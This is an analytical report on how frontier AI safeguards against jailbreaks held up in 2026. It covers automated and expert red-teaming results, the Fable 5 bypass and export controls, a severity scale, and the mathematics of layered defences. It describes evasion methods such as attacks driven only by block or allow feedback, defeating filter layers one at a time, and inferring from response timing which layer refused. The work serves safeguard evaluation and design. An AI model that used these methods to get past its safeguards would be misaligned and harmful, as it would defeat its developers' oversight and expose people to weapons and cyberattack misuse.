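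Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade that the programme had missed after 569,000 queries. This is strong evidence that such a programme can miss attacks that more skilled or better-equipped people can find. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable outside test of the production system, so its clean record comes from a smaller campaign than the one that missed the cascade's universal jailbreaks.

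### An automated attack in February 2026

The following month, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that worked against both Anthropic's classifiers and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack program's only feedback was whether the guard had blocked each attempt, which is the most restricted of the three levels of access that Nasr and colleagues describe.

UK AISI scored answers with a rubric that checks for specific technical details, using harmful biology questions that the program hadn't practised on.

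| Guard | Average score | Best score in 50 attempts per question | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | about $330 |
| GPT-5's input filter | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | about $210 |

The attack raised the average score against Anthropic's classifiers from 0% to 25.5%. Simple changes to how the questions were asked raised it further to 68%, so the 25.5% figure understates what an attacker could get. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme, and said it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against the classifiers with so little information.

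The two rows don't show which company's defences are stronger. The OpenAI result covers only an input filter, and OpenAI may also check a model's responses. UK AISI didn't specify in its announcement which version of Anthropic's classifiers it attacked, so its result can't be compared directly with the results for any of the four systems in the January paper.

The program made almost as many queries to develop one attack as human red-teamers had made to find four universal jailbreaks for the separate filters (695,000). But each query cost only about a twentieth of a cent, and the whole run cost about a hundredth of Anthropic's largest bounty. Running the program again would also need little skilled labour.

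The $330 doesn't include the work of building the program, which took UK AISI months. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help, and UK AISI withheld some details to make the attack harder to copy. UK AISI also points out that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, who would struggle to build such a program. This is a reasonable defence of the classifiers as long as skilled attackers don't share what they find.

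UK AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, so many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban long before the program finished. Such a ban would come from the company's monitoring of its users, not from the classifier, which judges each exchange separately. UK AISI expects that better classifiers alone will struggle to stop this kind of attack, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. It told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both have added measures against it, but its announcement gives no results for the updated defences.

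## How have frontier models' safeguards held up in 2026?

In 2026, the best-protected models resisted every attack in a large public comparison of known jailbreaks. But testers with inside information found universal jailbreaks for one of those models, often within hours.

The comparison comes from the AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July. Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 fixed attacks against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

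| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The attacks combine 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. For the expert set, one experienced red-teamer chose combinations that tend to work in practice. Compared with random combinations, this raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks succeeded most in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mainly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

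A newer model isn't always safer. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

The biology results are weaker evidence than the rest because the automated graders missed 33% of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. But if the 33% rate applied to the best jailbreaks, one that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only about 67% of them, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The ten universal biology jailbreaks counted for Grok 4.3 show that a jailbreak could still reach 75%, but others may have gone uncounted.

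### How the leaderboard prices a jailbreak

The table's costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing the team's spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks the team found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch article, gives a lower figure for Grok, $24, because it calculates the average for the cyber domain alone.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, but has to be sure that it's reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what such an attacker would spend. The attacker gives each candidate the same quick test on eight requests that the researchers used, and tries the survivors on a total of 103. That many tests are enough to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

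c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the quick test, V is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 when the successful jailbreaks are all different and rises when many are variations on one idea.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 100 of 1,000 candidates pass the quick test, 20 would pass both tests, and R is 1.5. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate, which cost about 88 cents, and needs about 50 candidates per success. Multiplying by R to correct for duplicates gives an expected cost of about $66 per success.

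By this estimate, one universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. For Grok, cyber is the cheapest domain by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the second estimate, at $206. This could be because many of the cyber jailbreaks are near-duplicates, which lower the average without giving an attacker many separate ways in. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

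When the team found no universal jailbreak, W was close to zero and the formula gave no finite cost. The team then followed the rule of three and replaced W with about 3, which gave a minimum cost of $14,200. This minimum is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in every domain and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't show which of these models is stronger. It applies only to an attacker who searches the same pool of attacks in the same way.

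### A minimum standard and what it leaves out

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a listed set of jailbreak techniques and their combinations. No known or easily discovered variant of these jailbreaks should reliably elicit usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

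The case for such a standard is that other developers already meet it. Fable 5 and Sol stopped these attacks, and the methods for stopping them are public. Timm and colleagues recommend separate input and output filters that consider the conversation's history, probes on the model's activations, and monitoring of its written reasoning before the user sees an answer. They also recommend training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

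Passing the standard shows less than failing it, because an adaptive attacker has more attacks to choose from. Let S be the set of fixed attacks and A the set of all attacks that an adaptive attacker might try. Since A includes everything in S,

success of the best attack in A ≥ success of the best attack in S

The leaderboard measures the right-hand side, so it gives a lower bound on a model's weakness. That bound is low for Fable 5 and Sol, but their true weakness may be greater by an amount the leaderboard doesn't measure. The bound may also become less informative as developers train their safeguards on the listed techniques, unless FAR.AI keeps adding new techniques, as it plans to.

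### What testers with deeper access found

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing and often needed only hours to develop them. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, and they didn't seem to reduce the model's ability. A long task gives a guard many chances to block the attack, so a jailbreak that works throughout one is more serious than one that gets a single answer.

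OpenAI published the card on July 9, and Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13. Both results can be correct because the two teams ran different tests. UK AISI could revise its attacks after each failure, while FAR.AI used a fixed set. UK AISI also had much more access than FAR.AI, which had only what an ordinary customer gets. UK AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the classifiers' verdict on each attempt as it happened, and the reasoning of the "safety reasoner", the slower model that makes the final decision to block.

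FAR.AI also presumably tested a stronger version than UK AISI did, because by the launch OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. UK AISI still expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

GPT-5.5 shows the same contrast. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Timm and colleagues later ran their 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, either because the updates had worked or because the fixed set of attacks missed the remaining vulnerabilities.

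Outside attackers don't have UK AISI's access, so they would probably need longer. But hiding the information that access provides only slows an attacker down. In February, UK AISI's automated attack beat classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI using only feedback on whether each attempt was blocked.

Better safeguards can still make jailbreaks take much longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the more resistant one. But the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

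### OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor. It tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks for AI agents.

| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
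| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely affected the model's ability, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could have used nearly all of it. The original safeguards stopped most of the tasks. The final zero applies only to this jailbreak, which OpenAI had studied in order to block it. UK AISI's results make it unlikely that other jailbreaks would also have scored zero. Those results also show that even a very large automated search can miss attacks that skilled people find quickly.

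The card also reports that GPT-5.6's monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on deliberately difficult examples. OpenAI built the two sets of examples separately, so their difficulty may differ, but the gap is consistent with the universal jailbreaks that the card attributes to UK AISI, which were all in the cyber domain. Cyber misuse is probably harder to detect because security professionals do much of the same work as attackers, such as breaking into systems, but with the owner's permission.

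### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The potential harm from a safeguard failure grew in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's risk scale. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI kept the same general design for its guards and put more effort into the model's own refusals. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company replayed known cyber jailbreaks against the full system, none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. However, its searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and the company added measures against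 them, according to Astra's system card.

Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the relevant tasks, so milder jailbreaks could exist without appearing in the result. The testers also seem to have had less information than those who tested GPT-5.6. Astra's system card mentions feedback on which stage blocked an attempt, while GPT-5.6's private testers could also read the safety reasoner's reasoning.

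The card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't include a test in which UK AISI attacked Astra's safeguards with the same access it had to GPT-5.6's. Such a test would have allowed a more direct comparison. UK AISI did examine Astra before its release, but its tests in the card cover the model's alignment and how well people can monitor its behaviour. Without the same testers and access, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement since GPT-5.6 comes from stronger safeguards.

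SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra was safer on this test but somewhat more restrictive, and it still answered about one in six of the requests it should have refused. These figures count refusals by the model and its guards together.

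SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's next flagship model that ran without its biology classifiers. It rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models tested without classifiers had refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the benchmark. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout.

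This is good evidence that a guard can compensate for a fault in the model it protects. It also shows why testers need to examine each layer separately. A test of the full system alone would have shown no problem, but the model itself would have done almost nothing to stop anyone who got past the classifiers.

### How a bypass of Fable 5 led to export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. It also released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about as well on cyber tests as Opus 4.8, a weaker model, because its cyber requests fall back to Opus 4.8.

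The early test results were good. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reports that an automated attacker in Anthropic's own tests had a success rate of 5.4%, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back to an earlier point whenever a classifier blocked it. Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple and it had seen no success on more realistic ones. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

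Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Anthropic, the US government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on both models on June 12, three days after their release. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from accessing the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

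The order's focus on foreign nationals suggests that the government worried that other countries would gain the model's cyberattack abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep Fable 5 users from abilities that Anthropic reserved for a few partners. If one bypass worked within days, others might unlock more of those abilities. This explanation is an inference from the order and its timing, because the public account of the government's reasons comes mainly from Anthropic.

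Anthropic replied that an attacker would have gained little from bypassing Fable 5's classifiers, because other models had the same capabilities. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic also says that the bypass reached only the classifiers' "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

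The comparison with weaker models is a strong argument about the outputs in Amazon's report. It's a less convincing argument about the technique, because Amazon looked only for certain vulnerabilities, and the same technique might have found harder ones in other software. The exploit also fits poorly with Anthropic's description of the behaviour as routine defensive work. Anthropic later classed exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic's defence of the exploit therefore depends on weaker models being able to produce it too.

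Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says responses in the remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the US government's CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions "extraordinarily strong".

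The 99% figure measures resistance to one known technique, which an attacker could change until the new classifier no longer recognised it. FAR.AI tested the updated system in mid-July, and the test is some evidence that the safeguards hold against a wider range of known attacks, but not that they would hold against a revised version of this technique.

Anthropic has since let Opus 5 do some work on vulnerabilities in source code, but says the model's cyber safeguards are otherwise the same as Fable 5's. Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the vulnerabilities it finds, so Anthropic can accept more risk with it.

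### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how much a jailbreak matters, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure this. In July Anthropic proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

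A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have, and helps experts as well as novices |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack with little effort or skill |
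| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the rater stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find this flaw. The flaw has been well known since it became public in December 2021, and every vulnerability scanner detects it. The jailbreak therefore gives the attacker zero capability gain and is rated CJS-0, even if it works on the first try and anyone can find it online.

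If the same thing had happened in December 2021, when, in Anthropic's example, no other tool could find the flaw, capability gain would be above zero and the rater would go on to the other axes. The technique scores zero for breadth if it can find only this one flaw, and higher if it also finds other kinds. It scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work to discover or if a trusted researcher has kept it secret.

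The rater can then raise the provisional level but never lower it. One listed reason is that the jailbreak has produced a new, critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software. A flaw like Log4Shell, from 2021, would seem to qualify. The rater can also raise the level if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

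The model's output and the attack success rate are the same in both years. The severity differs because the success rate measures how often a jailbreak works, while capability gain depends on how much a success helps an attacker. A jailbreak that works 90% of the time but finds only flaws that any scanner would find is CJS-0. One that works 2% of the time but finds serious flaws that nobody else knows about could rank much higher. Reliability still affects the rating, because a jailbreak that needs many retries scores lower on ease of weaponization. Capability gain is also lower if an expert has to pick the few useful results out of many bad ones.

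The rating depends heavily on judgement, especially about capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score zero or close to it there, and a zero would determine the overall rating by itself. A rater who considered what else someone might find with the same technique could score it higher. A model's developer has an interest in the lower score, so it matters who does the rating.

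The total score also counts how widely a jailbreak is known, so one known only to its discoverer gets a lower provisional level than the same jailbreak after publication. That makes sense when a company is deciding how quickly to respond, but the rating can go out of date as soon as the technique leaks.

The tools attackers already have also change over time, and they include other AI models. A rater has to decide whether to count models that an attacker must first jailbreak. If Grok 4.5 could do the same task and jailbreaking it costs under $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little. The Fable 5 jailbreak would then be rated less severe because of another company's weak safeguards.

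## Do several layers multiply protection or share weaknesses?

Several layers usually stop more attacks than one, but far fewer than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The case for layers starts from that multiplication. If two guards each miss 5% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 0.25%. A third guard of the same quality would reduce it to about 0.01%. Security engineers call this approach defence in depth. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that nothing can pass straight through the stack.

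The calculation is correct only if the guards' misses are unrelated, and it describes attacks that arrive at random. A real attacker chooses what to send and can learn from each refusal.

### Attacks that are hard for every guard

Guards trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 4% of attacks are hard, and each of two guards misses 90% of these but only 1.46% of the rest, with the guards' misses independent within each group.

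| | Share of attacks | Missed by each guard | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attacks | 4% | 90% | 81% |
| Other attacks | 96% | 1.46% | 0.02% |
| All attacks | 100% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

Each guard still misses 5% overall, but both miss the same 3.3%, about thirteen times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. A third guard of the same kind would reduce this only to 2.9%.

A less accurate guard could add more protection. Suppose the second guard missed 10% of hard and easy attacks alike. That is twice the first guard's miss rate, but the two together would miss only 0.5%.

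Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If p and q are the miss rates of two layers and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of inputs that both miss is

pq + ρ · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q))

When ρ is 0, only the product pq remains. In the example with hard attacks, ρ is about 0.63.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how far real guards depart from independence. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, such as deleting a database, and a guard should have blocked 560 of them. Four of the five guards were language models, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text.

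| Pair of guards | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

where P is the share that all the layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two unrelated guards give n = 2. The imaginary pair with the hard attacks gives 1.14. Yang's pairs of language models were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one language model about 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing the second language model from a different company made little difference.

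A guard's own accuracy poorly predicted how much it would add to a system. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed. Yang also found that one model's miss rate was 1.4% if the cases it referred to a person counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. A guard that often refers cases for human review adds much less to a system that has no reviewers.

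The result for fixed rules doesn't show that they would stop an attacker. Nobody adapted to the guards in this test, and someone who knew the rules could phrase an action so that no rule matched it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for.

### An attacker needs only one gap

If 0.25% of an attacker's candidates get past both guards, trying candidates at random takes 400 attempts on average to succeed. With the correlated guards, the average is 31. Even 400 attempts is a modest number for a program, half the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed theirs for each scenario.

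A determined attacker searches for harmful prompts that both guards miss, rather than choosing prompts at random. The number of such prompts affects how long the search takes, but the attacker needs only one that still gets a useful answer from the target model. Two guards can therefore have a low joint miss rate on old attacks and still be vulnerable to a new one.

Researchers can miss weaknesses that layers share, depending on how they test them. If they attack each layer separately, they learn which harmful requests can get past each one with a different prompt, but not whether a single prompt can get past them all. If they run the same recorded prompts through every layer, they can measure how correlated the layers' failures are, but the prompts haven't been adapted to the combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that only an attack on the assembled system measures what its operator will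 face.

They carried out such an attack on a system with seven layers. The layers were a guard model with eight billion parameters, two activation probes, two filters for odd-looking text, an instruction that reminded the target model to refuse harmful requests, and a layer that made several altered copies of the prompt and took a majority vote on the responses. The target was Vicuna 7B, an older open model with weak refusals. An automated attacker that knew the design ran three separate searches for each of 100 harmful requests. The ASR below is the share of the 300 searches that ended in a harmful answer.

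| System | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 74% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| Best of the other six layers alone | 65% |
| Those six layers together, estimated from separate attacks | 47% |
| Those six layers together, attacked as a whole | 57% |
| All seven layers, attacked as a whole | 2% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection. With all seven layers, the attack success rate (ASR) was too close to the guard's 3% alone for the test to show any benefit from the other six. Without the guard, those six layers together had an ASR about seven percentage points lower than the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

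Chance could explain much of the gap between the estimated 47% and the measured 57%. The estimate counts only requests on which the attack beat every layer in separate searches, and a search can fail by bad luck. Two runs against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62. Each run succeeds on 74% of requests, but by the formula above, both would succeed on only about 67%. The gap is still a good reason not to estimate a system's strength from separate attacks on its parts, because the estimate makes the system look safer than it is.

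The same comparison helps explain why the layers failed together. Among the six weaker layers, no pair's failures were clearly more correlated than those of two runs of the attack with no defence. Some requests were easy to get answered whichever layer was present. Differences in difficulty between requests accounted for 71% of the correlation with Vicuna, and for 34% in a repeat of the test with Llama 2, which refuses more readily. With Llama 2 as the target, the attack success rate was 6.3% against the six weaker layers together and 5.3% against the best of them alone.

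The guard model's strong result also depended on the attacker. A second program, which rewrote each request after reading the target's reply, got past the guard on 19% of attempts, although it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates. The seven-layer system's 2% would probably rise against this attacker too, since the other layers added so little protection. Both targets were small, old models, so the exact figures may not apply to current commercial systems.

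Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of prompt-injection filters, though they give no separate success rates for these.

### Solving one layer at a time

Suppose each of two layers passes one candidate in 1,000, and their decisions are unrelated. An attacker who learns only whether a candidate passed both layers needs about

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

tries on average. If the attacker can find a solution for the first layer, keep it, and then find one for the second, the search takes about

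1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000

tries. A combination lock has the same weakness if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number. With L layers that each pass a share q of candidates, the joint search takes about 1/qᴸ tries and the separate searches take L/q. Adding a layer therefore multiplies the attacker's work in the first case but only adds to it in the second.

This shortcut requires a solution to each layer that still works when combined with the other. If solving the second layer leaves the first one solved only a fraction c of the time, and the attacker starts again after each failure, the search takes about 2,000/c tries. That is 20,000 tries at c = 10%, and the number reaches the full million only if c falls to 0.2%.

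In some systems, changing an attack to get past one layer can make it less effective against another. When Chang and colleagues reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to avoid the first of the two comparisons in GuardrailAgent's input filter, 16.1% passed it, but only 3.3% also passed the second, and 1.4% drew a harmful answer. The original jailbreaks did better, with 6.9% passing the whole filter and 4.9% drawing a harmful answer. The rewording may have removed some of what made the jailbreaks work, though an attacker who adapted to both comparisons might avoid that loss.

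McKenzie and colleagues tested an open pipeline on which ordinary attacks had an ASR of 0%. An attack that targeted the layers one at a time reached 71%, or 33% without access to the target pipeline. This is the clearest evidence that a perfect score against ordinary attacks can be a poor guide to how layers will do against an attack designed for them. The pipeline's models were small and its guards had less specialised training than Anthropic's, so a commercial system might do better. On the other hand, its thresholds were stricter than would be practical for most products.

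Layers have a better record against attackers who don't adapt. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak against the strongest safeguards it tested, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* credits to more than a year of investment in layered defences. This is evidence for the approach as a whole, but FAR.AI didn't remove individual layers to measure how much each contributed.

### Guards that read different information

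A second layer adds the most protection when it catches attacks that the first one misses, which is more likely if the two use different information. Two guards that read the same text may share a blind spot, because the same disguise can get a harmful request past both. An activation probe reads the target model's internal activations, so if the target decodes the disguised request, the probe may detect the harmful meaning even when the wording looks innocent.

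Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external guards, which are separate models that read the text. One guard was about a third the size of the other. They tested all three on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had not been used to train the classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger guard's scores than the two guards' scores were with each other, although all three classifiers were trained on similar data.

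The team then combined the guards in pairs by averaging their scores. Pairing the probe with the larger guard gave the lowest attack success rate of any pair, well below either one's rate alone. Pairing the two external guards lowered the rate only modestly.

An imaginary example shows why averaging works better when scores are less correlated. Suppose each guard's scores on harmless text follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To flag 0.1% of harmless text, a single guard needs a threshold of 3.09. If the correlation between the two guards' scores is r, the average of the two has a smaller spread, and the threshold that flags the same 0.1% is

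3.09 × √((1 + r) / 2)

The threshold is 2.93 for r = 0.8 and 2.39 for r = 0.2. An attack that scores 2.6 with both guards would pass either one alone. It would also pass the highly correlated pair, but the less correlated pair would block it. Harmless text rarely gets a high score from two guards that make different mistakes, so the operator can set a lower threshold without blocking more harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues measured correlation on attacks, not on harmless text, so their result supports this explanation only indirectly.

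The attacks were also recorded beforehand, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the new combination. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the same data they used for testing, which biases the results in the combinations' favour, though an equally weighted average of the probe and the larger guard worked almost as well. Human red-teamers later attacked the production system, which combines a probe with an external guard, and found one high-risk vulnerability. They could adapt to the combination, but the team didn't run the same test on an otherwise identical system without the probe, so we can't tell how much the probe contributed.

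The production system is also a cascade, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low never has to face the external guard. If each stage missed 5% of attacks independently, the cascade would miss

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

compared with 0.25% if either guard could block alone. The first stage therefore has to miss very little, even if it passes on many harmless exchanges.

More direct tests of whether different information helps against an adaptive attacker have had mixed results. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but none of the 300 prompts that the attacker had adapted to it on Vicuna. A safeguard that reads different information adds little protection if it is easy to fool. This probe read only one of the network's internal layers, though, and Cunningham and colleagues found that probes worked better when they read all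 of them, so a probe that did so might have held up better.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for LADE, a detector that uses latent safety signals instead of a separate guard's verdict. The attacker had access to the weights and searched for prompts that would both draw a harmful answer from Llama 3 8B and avoid detection. LADE caught 24 of 50 prompts, while WildGuard caught 11 and the other guards caught at most one each. The paper suggests that a separate guard is easier to evade because the attacker can pursue the two goals more independently. With LADE, changes that help a prompt avoid detection may make it less likely to draw a harmful answer.

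This advantage shrank as the attacker worked harder. The team gave LADE examples of prompts that had evaded it and then adapted the attack to the improved version, which caught 48% of the new prompts, compared with 24% for the original. The test covers one kind of attack and few prompts, so it is only early evidence that such signals make a useful extra layer.

### Guards with different training

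Different training should also help, because guards that learned from the same examples are likely to miss the same attacks. Yang's results suggest that buying a second guard from another company adds little, even though it is an easy way to get different training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they share a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so an operator who picks the two most accurate guards may end up with two that fail on the same inputs.

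Repeating a training run can change which jailbreaks succeed more than changing the training data does. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 150 small models built from 25 collections of data. They recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts got past each model's refusals, then compared pairs of models.

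| What the two models shared | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that also worked reliably on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A reliable jailbreak here is one that got past a model's refusals at least nine times in ten. Most of the drop came from retraining on the same data, and changing the data added little. Two guards fine-tuned from the same base model may therefore share more weaknesses than their separate fine-tuning suggests. But more than half of the reliable jailbreaks still carried over to models trained on different data. The study tested refusals, not guards, and used fixed prompts on models with one billion parameters, so it supports the rule only by analogy.

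There is less evidence from adaptive attacks, and it mostly concerns the target model's training. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) took web pages that an adaptive attacker had used successfully against defended agents running on a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and tried them unchanged on agents with the same defences but models from two other families. More than 80% of attempts succeeded in each of the 42 combinations. Jain and colleagues had found much less transfer between frontier models, with replayed attacks working 12% of the time, but their attackers had beaten different models in different tasks.

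Neither study changed the guard while keeping the target the same. Hu's team compared guards from different families under adaptive attack and found that Llama Guard 3 protected a Llama model about as well as the others did. This suggests that a guard from the target's own family isn't necessarily a worse choice, but the team tested one guard at a time. A direct test would use two guards on one target, vary how similar the guards' training was, and let an attacker adapt to each pair.

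### Hiding which layer refused

An attacker can defeat layers one at a time only with some sign of progress. McKenzie and colleagues report that knowing which layer had blocked an attempt was critical to their 71% result. They recommend giving every refusal the same form and response time. Response time can reveal the layer even when the wording is identical, because an input filter can refuse before the target model writes anything, while an output filter has to wait for some text. A reply that stops partway also shows that the prompt passed the input filter.

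Removing these signs would mean delaying early refusals and holding back responses until the output filter had checked them. Honest developers would also lose information that Anthropic's interface now provides about which classifier blocked a request.

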